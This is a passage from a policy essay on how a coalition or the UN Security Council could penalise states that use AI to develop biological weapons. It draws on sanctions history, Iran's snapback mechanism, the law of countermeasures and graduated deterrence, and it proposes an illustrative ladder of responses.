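A government also has to believe that it can avoid sanctions by complying. Miller discusses this problem in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the think tank CNAS. Iraq dismantled its forbidden weapons programmes after the 1991 war but remained under severe sanctions, and the United States still invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes that year, but in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow Libya's leader. In 2018 President Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran although it was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

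In the earlier example, a dependent government that would lose 50 units by building a bomb and nothing by abstaining has good reason to abstain. But if it expects to lose 40 units anyway, over human rights or some other quarrel, building the bomb adds only 10 to its losses. That is less than the 20 the bomb is worth, so the same threatened penalty no longer deters it.

Rewards can fail for the same reason. Andrew Coe, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that American inducements did not sway France or Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they gave up their programmes.

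Miller recommends consulting Congress more closely on any deal so that the next president is less likely to abandon it. He also recommends providing sanctions relief promptly, perhaps with government export credits. He would give weapons priority over other disputes, even if that sometimes meant lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. It would be hard to win support for that in a case like Sudan's, where the other dispute is over a civil war with mass atrocities.

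The 1991 Act improves on the original Glenn Amendment by listing what a government must do to have its sanctions lifted. But one condition is restitution to the victims, and a government that denies the attack, as Sudan's does, cannot easily pay it without admitting to the attack.

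## What happened when the Security Council promised consequences in advance?

The UN Security Council can order every country to impose a penalty, whereas American sanctions laws bind only the United States. At least four times since 2002, the Council has announced what would follow if a named government broke its rules on weapons. For Syria and North Korea, members had to vote again before any penalty took effect. For Iraq, they disagreed about whether another vote was needed. For Iran, the penalty would return automatically unless members voted to stop it.

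| Resolution | Act that would bring a response | Promised response | What still needed a vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1441 (Iraq, 2002) | False declarations and failure to cooperate with inspectors | "Serious consequences" | Disputed | The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 without a further vote |
| 2118 (Syria, 2013) | Any use of chemical weapons, or other non-compliance | Unnamed measures under Chapter VII | The measures | Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017 |
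| 2397 (North Korea, 2017) | A nuclear test or intercontinental missile launch | Tighter limits on petroleum | The new limits | Russia and China vetoed them in May 2022 |
| 2231 (Iran, 2015) | "Significant non-performance" of the nuclear deal | Return of earlier UN sanctions | Keeping the sanctions lifted | Sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China do not recognise them |

### "Serious consequences" for Iraq

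On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Under the resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration and failure to cooperate would count as a further breach. Inspectors would report the breach, and the Council would meet at once to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled its repeated warnings that Iraq would face "serious consequences", but did not say what they were or who would decide on them.

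The record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) shows that members understood these words to promise different things. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" for war and that any new breach would come back to the Council for discussion. But he added that if the Council then failed to act decisively, nothing in the text would stop a member from enforcing earlier resolutions itself. The French ambassador understood that the Council would keep control at every stage. Syria said it had voted in favour after receiving assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack Iraq.

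The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution. They abandoned it on 17 March 2003, facing likely French and Russian vetoes, and the invasion began three days later. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, argued that Resolution 1441 required only a discussion, because the drafters would have explicitly required another decision if they had wanted one. In his view, Iraq's breach revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990. Opponents replied that only the Council could revive it. In 2004 Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the war illegal.

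The warning may have had some effect. Inspectors returned to Iraq within three weeks, after nearly four years away. But Iraq had already offered to readmit them in September, and American forces were gathering nearby. The vague wording made a unanimous vote possible, but Saddam Hussein had to guess what would avert a war, and the United States, the Council's strongest member, was free to act on its own interpretation and faulty intelligence.

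### Promises to punish Syria and North Korea

The Council was more definite with Syria in 2013. In Resolution 2118 it decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria broke the terms of its chemical disarmament, or if anyone in the country used chemical weapons, according to extracts published by Rappler (2013). The United Nations' *Security Council requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) records that the vote was again unanimous. But Chapter VII measures range from travel bans to military force, and the Council set no deadline for choosing among them.

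In 2015 the Council created a team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The UN ran it jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2016 the team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for one mustard gas attack. Each of these findings met the Council's condition.

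On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on 21 people and organisations and a ban on supplying helicopters to the Syrian government. Nine members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Russia disputed the evidence, and China said it was too early to act while investigations continued. That autumn Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation. It ended in November, three weeks after the investigators blamed the government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. These vetoes left any punishment to the United States and its allies.

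The UN Security Council made its most exact promise to North Korea. *Resolution 2397 (2017)* limited the country's imports to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. In it, the Council expressed its "determination" to take significant measures after any further launch. It made a firmer commitment for a nuclear test or an intercontinental missile launch, deciding that it "will take action to restrict further" the export of petroleum to North Korea. But it named neither an amount nor a deadline, so any cut, however small or late, would have kept the promise.

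North Korea launched an intercontinental missile on 24 March 2022. Magnier (2022) reported that the United States proposed cutting the limit on crude oil to 3 million barrels and also lowering the limit on refined products. On 26 May, 13 members voted for the draft and Russia and China vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022). Both had voted for the promise in 2017. The Chinese ambassador argued that ten earlier sanctions resolutions had not solved the problem and that Washington had failed to reward North Korea's restraint in 2018. Japan's ambassador replied that the inconsistency between the two votes damaged the Council's credibility.

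More than four years had passed between the promise and the vote, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier. Members can record what they intend to do, but nothing obliges them to vote that way later. The vetoes automatically triggered a General Assembly debate, scheduled for 8 June, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022). Russia and China had to defend themselves in public, a minor consequence for protecting a partner.

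The promise may still have deterred North Korea for a while, since it launched no intercontinental missile for more than four years after the Council made it. But North Korea announced a pause in testing in April 2018 as it prepared for summits with South Korea and the United States, and that diplomacy explains the gap at least as well as the threatened cut in oil.

### How snapback reversed the vote

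Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, without giving Russia or China the chance to veto them. The negotiators' answer was snapback, which the Council adopted unanimously in Resolution 2231, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reports. The procedure has four steps:

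1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another participant.
2. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it has not adopted the resolution by then, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

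Under the Syrian and North Korean promises, members had to vote to impose penalties, and one permanent member could block them. With Iran, members had to vote to keep sanctions lifted, so a permanent member's veto would bring the sanctions back. Members also did not need to negotiate the penalty again, because snapback restored measures they had agreed between 2006 and 2010.

A simple calculation shows how much the default matters. Suppose someone has accused a government, and each of the five permanent members decides independently whether to favour sanctions. Each has a 60% chance of favouring them if the government is guilty and a 10% chance if it is innocent. The calculation also assumes that each permanent member vetoes whatever it opposes, and it leaves out the ten elected members.

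| Rule | Chance of sanctions if guilty | Chance of sanctions if innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to punish | 8% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All five must agree to forgive (snapback) | 99% | 41% |
| A majority of the five decides, with no veto | 68% | 1% |

Snapback makes a response much more likely, which raises q in the deterrence formula. But it lets one mistaken or hostile member impose a penalty on an innocent government. In reality, permanent members vote in blocs, so the numbers would be less extreme. If France, Britain and the United States voted one way and Russia and China the other, the ordinary rule would never produce sanctions and snapback always would.

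### Who may set it off?

The United States was the first to try to use snapback. President Trump had left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the Council refused to extend an arms embargo on Iran. The United States then notified the Council of Iranian violations, arguing that it could do so because Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected that a country could not leave a deal and keep its rights under it. The Council's presidents, Indonesia and then Niger, declined to put a resolution to a vote.

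The United States declared on 19 September 2020 that UN sanctions on Iran were back in force. Almost no other government agreed, and the UN secretariat did nothing to restore them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. So an automatic procedure can still fail if members don't accept that the country that started it had the right to.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim because they had never left the deal. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025. France's ambassador said Iran had far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed and had restricted inspectors' access to key sites, according to UN News' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they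 did not think Iran had done enough.

On 19 September, only four of the fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and nine voted against. Global Issues reported that a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension also failed a week later. The UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. The resolution to keep them lifted had fallen five votes short of the nine it needed, so sanctions would have returned even if no member could have vetoed it.

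The Europeans had waited about six years after Iran began to exceed the limits. Using snapback would probably destroy what was left of the deal, and Iran had threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if they used it. They acted 51 days before 18 October 2025, when their right to use it would expire. Snapback removed the need to win a vote, but some government still had to be willing to start the process. The expiry date pressed the Europeans to act, because they would lose the power if they kept waiting, but it also gave Iran a reason to stall.

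The threat was somewhat weaker by then. American sanctions had already driven many foreign companies out of Iran, so the UN measures added less than they would have in 2016.

### The dispute since sanctions returned

Russia calls the European action illegal. Together with China, it argued that the three governments had broken the deal themselves, for instance by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023, and had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans had made a similar argument against the United States in 2020. Russia, China and Iran also maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council no longer has a role in dealing with Iran's nuclear programme. The Europeans and the United States answer that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

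Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that China and Russia do not consider themselves bound by the restored sanctions. According to VOA, the US government has accused Russia of breaching one of the restored resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. If Iran can still buy weapons from two permanent members of the Council, the sanctions restrict it less than their text suggests.

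Snapback also restored the committee that oversees the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to report violations. But appointing the experts and choosing a chair required agreement. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts, but members never approved them. The dispute spread to the Council's other work. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August 2026 members had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who would lead their committees that year.

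Two votes show that a veto can block the Council's decisions of substance but not decisions about its agenda. In March 2026, Russia and China tried to stop a discussion of the committee's work and lost by 11 votes to 2, according to Dawn's *US clashes with Russia and China at UN over Iran* (2026). On 17 September, the United States proposed extending the panel of experts for a year. The vote was again 11 to 2, but the draft failed because the two votes against were vetoes, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

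The week before, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). IAEA inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A longer war began in 2026. Iran's behaviour therefore cannot show what the restored sanctions achieved by themselves.

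Western governments are now looking for ways around the Council. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions on Iran, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). One precedent is the monitoring team that the United States and ten other countries formed after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea in March 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China can dismiss it as partisan.

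Members could have avoided part of this problem when they designed snapback. Resolution 2231 could have named a standing panel whose mandate and budget continued until the sanctions ended. Sanctions that start automatically are much weaker if members must vote every year to keep monitoring compliance.

### Would permanent members accept snapback for AI?

Snapback restores earlier sanctions, and the UN has no sanctions for misusing AI. To create a similar mechanism for AI, the Council would have to adopt sanctions and then suspend them, or decide that new sanctions would begin a set number of days after a complaint unless members voted to stop them. Any permanent member could veto either plan.

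When Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015, it applied to one country, was set to expire after ten years, and came with the removal of sanctions they disliked. A general rule on AI would remove no such sanctions, and it might last indefinitely and apply to governments nobody has yet accused, including friends of Russia and China. The two countries also learned in 2025 that a complaint by three European governments can succeed over their objections. Russia has said that any international dialogue on AI should rest on consensus, which is close to the opposite of snapback. The United States may like the power to trigger penalties alone, but it rejects new global governance of AI and would not want China to have the same power over American companies.

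In theory, snapback is the only one of the four designs that could penalise a permanent member. An accused state would need the Council to pass a resolution to escape the penalty, and a veto can only block a resolution, so China could not use its veto to protect itself. China would therefore be very unlikely to let the Council adopt such a rule without an exemption for itself, and the other four permanent members would probably want exemptions too. With those exemptions, the rule would not apply to Russia and China, both of which Weber suspects of having biological weapons programmes.

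Even without an exemption, the rule would be hard to enforce. Russia and China have paralysed a committee to help Iran, and either would presumably do more to protect itself. Other governments would also have to cut trade with an economy much larger than Iran's.

Powerful states have accepted automatic penalties in trade. Since the World Trade Organization began work in 1995, its rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject them. The winner can then get permission to retaliate under the same rule. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the European Union to impose about $4 billion a year in tariffs on American goods over an illegal tax break, which Congress later repealed. Governments accepted this system because each expected to be the accuser as often as the accused, and because the penalties were limited to the harm done.

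They also found a way to avoid the penalty. The United States began blocking the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December 2019. A losing country can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case unresolved. As with the Iran panel, the automatic penalty depended on appointments that were not automatic.

Snapback could be more useful in a deal with a country already under UN sanctions. If North Korea accepted limits on its weapons in return for relief, the Council could suspend some sanctions and restore them if investigators found a biological weapons programme, whether or not the programme used AI. A coalition outside the Council could make its own sanctions return by default in the same way, without needing any permanent member's consent. It could also let a majority of its members stop a penalty, which in the earlier calculation protected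 an innocent government far better than requiring all members to agree.

### Penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention

No country can veto penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because two-thirds of the members voting can decide when consensus fails. If a member doesn't correct a violation by the deadline, the conference of all members can suspend its rights under the treaty. The conference can recommend collective measures for a violation that could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, and it brings especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

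The conference used the first of these powers against Syria in 2021. After Russia ended the joint investigation of Syrian attacks, OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify culprits itself. In April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites used in the attacks. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the conference suspended its rights by 87 votes to 15, with Russia among those opposed and 34 states abstaining.

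Syria could no longer vote in the OPCW, stand for its executive council or hold office in it. It still had to meet all its obligations, including accepting inspections. No member had lost these rights before, but the loss mattered little to a government fighting for survival, and the penalty came four years after the attacks. In November 2023 the conference also recommended that countries stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment it could use to make weapons. That would hurt Syria more, but governments are free to ignore a recommendation.

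The OPCW's members can also impose a minor consequence on a permanent member of the Security Council. In November 2023, Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. The vote was not a formal penalty, and Russia kept its other rights.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable powers, and its meetings work by consensus, so any member can block a proposal to add them. Even if a majority ratified an amendment, it would bind only the countries that accepted it.

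## How severe should each response be?

A coalition must choose penalties that are proportionate in two senses. In law, a response must not be excessive in relation to the wrong. In strategy, each penalty must be large enough to deter an act and still leave the violator with a reason not to do something worse. A response can meet one standard and fail the other. A trade ban on a country that has released a germ may be lawful, but it will not have deterred the release if the country was already under the same ban for researching the germ.

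### What a wronged state may lawfully do

Many penalties break no rule, so they need no legal excuse. A government may cut voluntary aid, recall its ambassador or stop its companies from selling to another country, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Chatham House (2024), a London think tank, notes that many responses open to the victim of a cyberattack are lawful in themselves.

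A penalty needs a legal justification if it would break an obligation to the target, as freezing its central bank's assets or banning its airline might. The law excuses some of these acts as countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a state takes because another state broke the law first. The usual statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), better known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

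Under the Articles, an injured state may act only against the state responsible for an actual breach. It must first call on that state to comply, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps, such as a temporary asset freeze, before giving notice. As far as possible, it should choose measures it can reverse. It may not violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats. If it has misjudged the facts, it may be responsible for a breach of its own.

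Countermeasures must end once the other state has stopped the violation and made reparation, which complicates declaring a penalty in advance. The International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles describes countermeasures as "a form of inducement, not punishment". The American sanctions law of 1991 normally keeps its penalties in place for at least a year. If a coalition copied that rule and a violator stopped and made reparation within three months, any part of the penalty that breached a treaty would be unlawful for the remaining nine months.

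The coalition could limit the fixed part of its penalty to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. States could also agree to a special system of penalties by treaty, as World Trade Organization members have done. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so this works better among coalition members than against outsiders.

States can use countermeasures only in response to a breach. No general treaty forbids having a dangerous AI model, so states cannot use countermeasures against a government merely for having one. Refusing to discuss a suspicious laboratory comes closer to a breach, because BWC members have promised to consult and cooperate when problems arise.

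A countermeasure must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of all Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the harsher American measure because a principle of aviation policy was at stake as well as Pan Am's losses. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Hungary had broken its agreement, but the diversion deprived it of its fair share of a shared river.

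When investigators catch a biological weapons programme early, nobody has yet been measurably injured. But the gravity of the breach also counts, so a coalition could defend sanctions that harm the violator far more than the violation has harmed anyone so far. It would struggle to defend cutting off a population's medicines in response to what a few officials did in a laboratory.

### May states that nobody attacked join in?

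The Articles clearly give an injured state the right to take countermeasures. Most members of a coalition would not be victims in any ordinary sense, and lawyers disagree about whether such third states may break their own obligations in order to punish a violator.

Some states have bypassed treaty procedures to respond to repression in another country. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States withdrew the landing rights of the Polish and Soviet airlines without following the procedures in its aviation treaties. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights over the repression in Kosovo. Its treaty required a year's notice, but the British government argued that President Milosevic had forfeited the right to insist on it because of his record on human rights. Yugoslavia called the ban unlawful. The International Law Commission reviewed these and similar cases in 2001, found the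 law "uncertain", and left open whether such measures are lawful.

Governments still disagree about whether third states may take countermeasures. Estonia, Poland and the Netherlands have endorsed the idea in some form, while France and Canada have rejected it, at least for cyberattacks. *Countermeasures of Others* describes recent proposals for states to support each other's countermeasures or take them together. Asada's 2025 proposal for the Commission's future work, *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, calls the issue "extremely contentious" and recommends leaving it out.

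The dispute has practical consequences for the $280 billion of Russian state assets that the G7 countries froze after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *From Deep Freeze to Seize*, Buatte (2026) argues that countermeasures are the G7 countries' best legal basis for confiscating the assets. Confiscation fits the rule on reversibility less easily than a freeze does, because a government can release frozen assets but would find it much harder to return money it had already spent on rebuilding Ukraine.

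A coalition acting on biological weapons may be able to avoid the dispute. Under Article 42 of the Articles, a breach can injure every party to a treaty if each party's compliance depends on everyone else's. The International Law Commission gives a disarmament treaty as an example. On that reading, a secret weapons programme would injure every other party to the BWC, and each could respond in its own right.

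The Commission wanted this rule to stay narrow, covering only breaches that radically change the position of all the other parties. A hidden arsenal might qualify, but a late report would not. A sceptic could object that most countries would go without biological weapons whatever a violator did, so their compliance doesn't depend on the violator's. The coalition could invoke the rule in its declaration, but shouldn't count on a court accepting the argument.

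### Force against a programme

Countermeasures may never involve force. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council authorises it. A high-level UN panel said in 2004 that a state may also act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. In self-defence, lawyers generally judge proportionality by the force needed to stop the attack, which may do more or less damage than the attack has already done.

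A laboratory that is years away from producing a weapon does not pose an imminent threat in this sense. Those who favour striking early argue that some weapons could do so much harm that waiting is too risky. In response, the panel warned against preventive strikes by single states because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It said that a government with good evidence should take it to the Council, and that if the Council refused to act, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment.

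The panel's answer is weaker for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. A biological weapon may not require a large plant whose construction gives years of warning, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action however good the evidence is. But when weapons work is hard to detect, a state acting alone is also more likely to bomb the wrong building, as the United States may have done at Al-Shifa.

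Israel tested the rule on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq intended to build nuclear bombs. Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack in Resolution 487. The Council noted that Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international safeguards, which inspectors said it had observed. Israel had not joined the treaty. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

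Defenders of the strike give it some of the credit for Iraq having no nuclear bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the strike pushed Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme. Governments have also responded inconsistently to such strikes. The Council did not condemn Israel for destroying a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

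The Charter's ban on threats matters especially for consequences declared in advance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be. A coalition would therefore probably break the law just by promising to bomb any laboratory caught designing a biological weapon.

### Why NATO gave up massive retaliation

The most severe threat is not always the most effective one, as NATO discovered in the Cold War. In January 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power" to deter communist aggression, and would choose where and how to respond. Most listeners took this to mean nuclear weapons. A nuclear force cost less than an army as large as the Soviet Union's, and NATO adopted a version of the policy in 1957.

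But the threat suited only a very large attack. Suppose the Soviet Union could gain 10 units by seizing a strip of West German territory and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear response. An open invasion is easy to attribute, so p is close to 1, and the threat deters if Soviet leaders believe the chance of a response (q) is above 1%. That belief was plausible while few Soviet weapons could reach American cities. Once Soviet missiles could destroy those cities, q for a minor attack might fall to 0.5%, making the expected penalty only 5, less than the gain. A conventional counterattack with a 50% chance of happening and a Soviet loss of 40 units would carry an expected penalty of 20.

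President Kennedy's administration pressed for more choices, and NATO adopted a strategy called flexible response in 1967. France, which opposed the change, had left the alliance's military command the year before. NATO would first try to defeat an attack at the level of force the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it could deliberately escalate, including by using a few nuclear weapons. An all-out nuclear response remained the last resort. The alliance did not say when it would move from one stage to the next.

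Many Europeans disliked the new strategy because they feared that a president with the option of a limited war might choose to fight one in Europe. The strategy also required larger conventional forces, which the allies never fully provided. Nobody can say which doctrine deterred better, since the Soviet Union did not attack under either. But the reasoning behind the new strategy applies to biological weapons. A threat to cut off all trade over one suspicious experiment would be about as believable as a threat of nuclear war over a strip of land. Milder threats work only if governments prepare the means to carry them out.

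### Leaving the violator something to lose

A coalition that punishes every violation as harshly as possible also leaves itself no harsher penalty to deter a state from going further. Suppose the penalty is 100 units for both researching a biological weapon and using one. Once a state has incurred the penalty for research, using the weapon adds nothing to its losses. If the penalty for research is 20 instead, using the weapon adds 80. Economists call the effect of this difference marginal deterrence. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that equal punishments for unequal crimes give people no reason to avoid the worse one.

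But lowering the penalty for research also makes research more attractive. Suppose research is worth 10 units to a state and use is worth another 30. Others have a 30% chance of identifying and punishing research, and a 60% chance of identifying and punishing use, because an attack leaves more evidence. The total penalty after use is always 100.

| Penalty for research | Expected penalty for research (gain: 10) | Expected extra penalty for use, after punishment for research (gain: 30) | What it deters |
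|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0 | Research only |
| 60 | 18 | 24 | Research only |
| 40 | 12 | 36 | Both |
| 20 | 6 | 48 | Use only |

In this example the research penalty has to lie between about 33 and 50. A real coalition could not calculate this range because it would not know how much the other government valued the weapon. It could still avoid making the penalty for research too small to matter or so large that no further penalty remains for an attack. Better detection would help with both. If the chance of punishing research rose from 30% to 60%, a penalty of 20 would have an expected value of 12, enough to deter research while leaving 80 in reserve.

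By the same logic, a government that expects the full penalty whether it admits to an old programme or waits for inspectors to find it will keep hiding it. Some governments would have a reason to come forward, hand over their records and destroy their stocks if doing so brought a much lower penalty. The law of countermeasures supports this approach, since it requires countermeasures to end when the violation does.

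### The danger of many small steps

Graduated penalties encourage a different kind of cheating, which strategists call salami tactics because the violator takes what it wants in thin slices. Suppose a state divides its programme into ten steps, each worth 3 units and bringing a penalty of 1. The state ends up 20 units ahead. Taking all ten steps at once would have gained it 30 units but brought a penalty of 100.

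Iran's nuclear programme followed this pattern after the United States left the 2015 deal. From May 2019, Iran announced a new departure from the deal's limits roughly every 60 days. The deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%. Iran enriched to 4.5% in July 2019, to 20% in January 2021 and to 60%, close to weapons grade, that April. No single step was dramatic enough to make the Europeans restore UN sanctions, and they waited until 2025 to do so.

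A coalition can respond by counting violations together and increasing the penalty for each new one. If the penalty is 1 unit for the first step, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, the penalty for the fourth exceeds the 3 units the state gains from it, so the state has no reason to take that step. Deadlines also help, because without them a violator can spend months at each stage promising to cooperate. Neither remedy works if the coalition can't detect the steps, and in biology many of them look like ordinary research.

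### What Ostrom found about mild first penalties

The best-known evidence for starting with mild penalties comes from *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of communities that shared a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation system, some of them for centuries. In the long-lasting ones, people who broke the rules usually faced graduated sanctions, which depended on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. A first fine was often tiny. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone taking wood or grass out of turn might settle the matter for a bottle of sake, while a persistent offender could lose access to the commons or even be banished.

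A small fine was enough because it showed the offender that others were watching, and showed everybody else that they weren't fools to obey. A harsh penalty might have turned a neighbour who made one mistake in a bad year against the arrangement. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found good overall evidence for Ostrom's principles.

Unlike a coalition facing a biological weapons programme, these communities had members who met often, could usually see who had broken a rule, and depended on the same resource. Most importantly, they could survive a first offence. One extra cow does a little damage to a pasture, and the village can raise the fine next time, but a warning about a second offence is of little use after a germ has killed millions of people.

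Ostrom's finding therefore applies better to the minor duties around biological weapons than to the weapons themselves. Missing laboratory reports, late answers and gaps in an AI company's records are common and can have innocent causes. A mild response to these breaches, followed by firmer ones, would probably improve compliance. But the coalition needs to respond severely to the first attack.

### An illustrative ladder

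The ladder below is the author's own illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a coalition outside the Security Council that suspects a state of using AI to develop a biological weapon.

| Response | Evidence required | Who decides | How the state can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One credible sign, such as an AI company's report or an unexplained purchase | Any coalition member | Give an explanation that documents support, within 30 days |
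| Request for inspection | No adequate explanation, or a second independent source | A majority of members | Admit inspectors within 60 days and resolve their questions |
| Loss of access to advanced AI services, synthetic DNA and specialised equipment | Refusal of inspection, or activity that inspectors cannot reconcile with the state's account | Starts by default unless a majority votes to stop it | Admit the inspectors or correct the account |
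| Targeted sanctions on the programme, its leaders and their banks | An independent panel's finding, based on at least two kinds of evidence, that the work has no peaceful justification | Starts 30 days after the finding unless a majority votes to stop it | Dismantle the programme under inspection, with relief at each agreed stage |
| Broad trade and financial sanctions, with food and medicine exempt | The panel's finding that the state used a biological weapon or gave one to someone else | Starts at once unless a majority votes to stop it | End the attacks, surrender the weapons and compensate victims |
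| Military force | Clear evidence of an attack that is under way or imminent, or a Security Council finding of a threat to peace | The victim and states it asks for help, or the Security Council | Stop the attack and give up the means to repeat it, or meet the Council's terms |

Suppose an AI company reports that a military institute has spent months asking a model how to alter a dangerous virus, and a member asks the government to explain. If the government says that the institute is working on a vaccine and its documents support this, the matter ends. If the government says nothing and then turns inspectors away, it loses access to the listed services and goods after 90 days as a penalty for refusing, since nobody has yet proved that there is a weapon.

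Ninety days is also enough time to clean out a laboratory, so the coalition could put sensitive DNA orders on hold as soon as it asks its first question. A hold would delay honest researchers but do little lasting harm. If a hold would breach a treaty, coalition members would need stronger evidence of a violation, even under the rule that allows urgent countermeasures before notice.

The coalition wouldn't have to start with the first response in the table. An attack would bring broad sanctions immediately, without prior consultations. Targeted sanctions would grow every few months while a programme continued, so that a state could not wait them out. They would stay well below broad sanctions, so that a state with a finished weapon would still have a good deal to lose by using it.

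Inspection would need the most preparation. UN experts already practise part of the task, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes a September 2022 exercise in Berlin that simulated an investigation of an alleged biological attack. Participants were training for the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which covers only the use of weapons, so the coalition would have to send its own team to a suspected laboratory. The coalition should also fund the independent panel until all sanctions end, so that nobody can shut it down by blocking a renewal, as Russia did to the UN panel on North Korea in 2024.

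The ladder leaves out sabotage because the target of a secret attack does not learn what it must do to make the attacks stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also lists escalation as a drawback of a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

Force is the least certain response on the list. Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so few governments would believe a threat to attack them over a laboratory. Against those countries, the coalition would be wiser to promise only the sanctions its members have already agreed to pay for.

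## Could cutting off computing power or sabotaging AI projects serve as a penalty?

Losing access to AI seems a natural penalty for misusing it, and many governments depend on foreign suppliers. They may rent a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and reaches users over the internet, or buy chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese one made. The suppliers' governments could block the rental or the chip sales. A much more drastic penalty would be to disable the offending country's data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models.

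| Response | Who controls it | How fast it works | Can it be undone? | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | The AI company | Minutes, once the company has spotted the user | Yes, at once | Colleagues who share the account |
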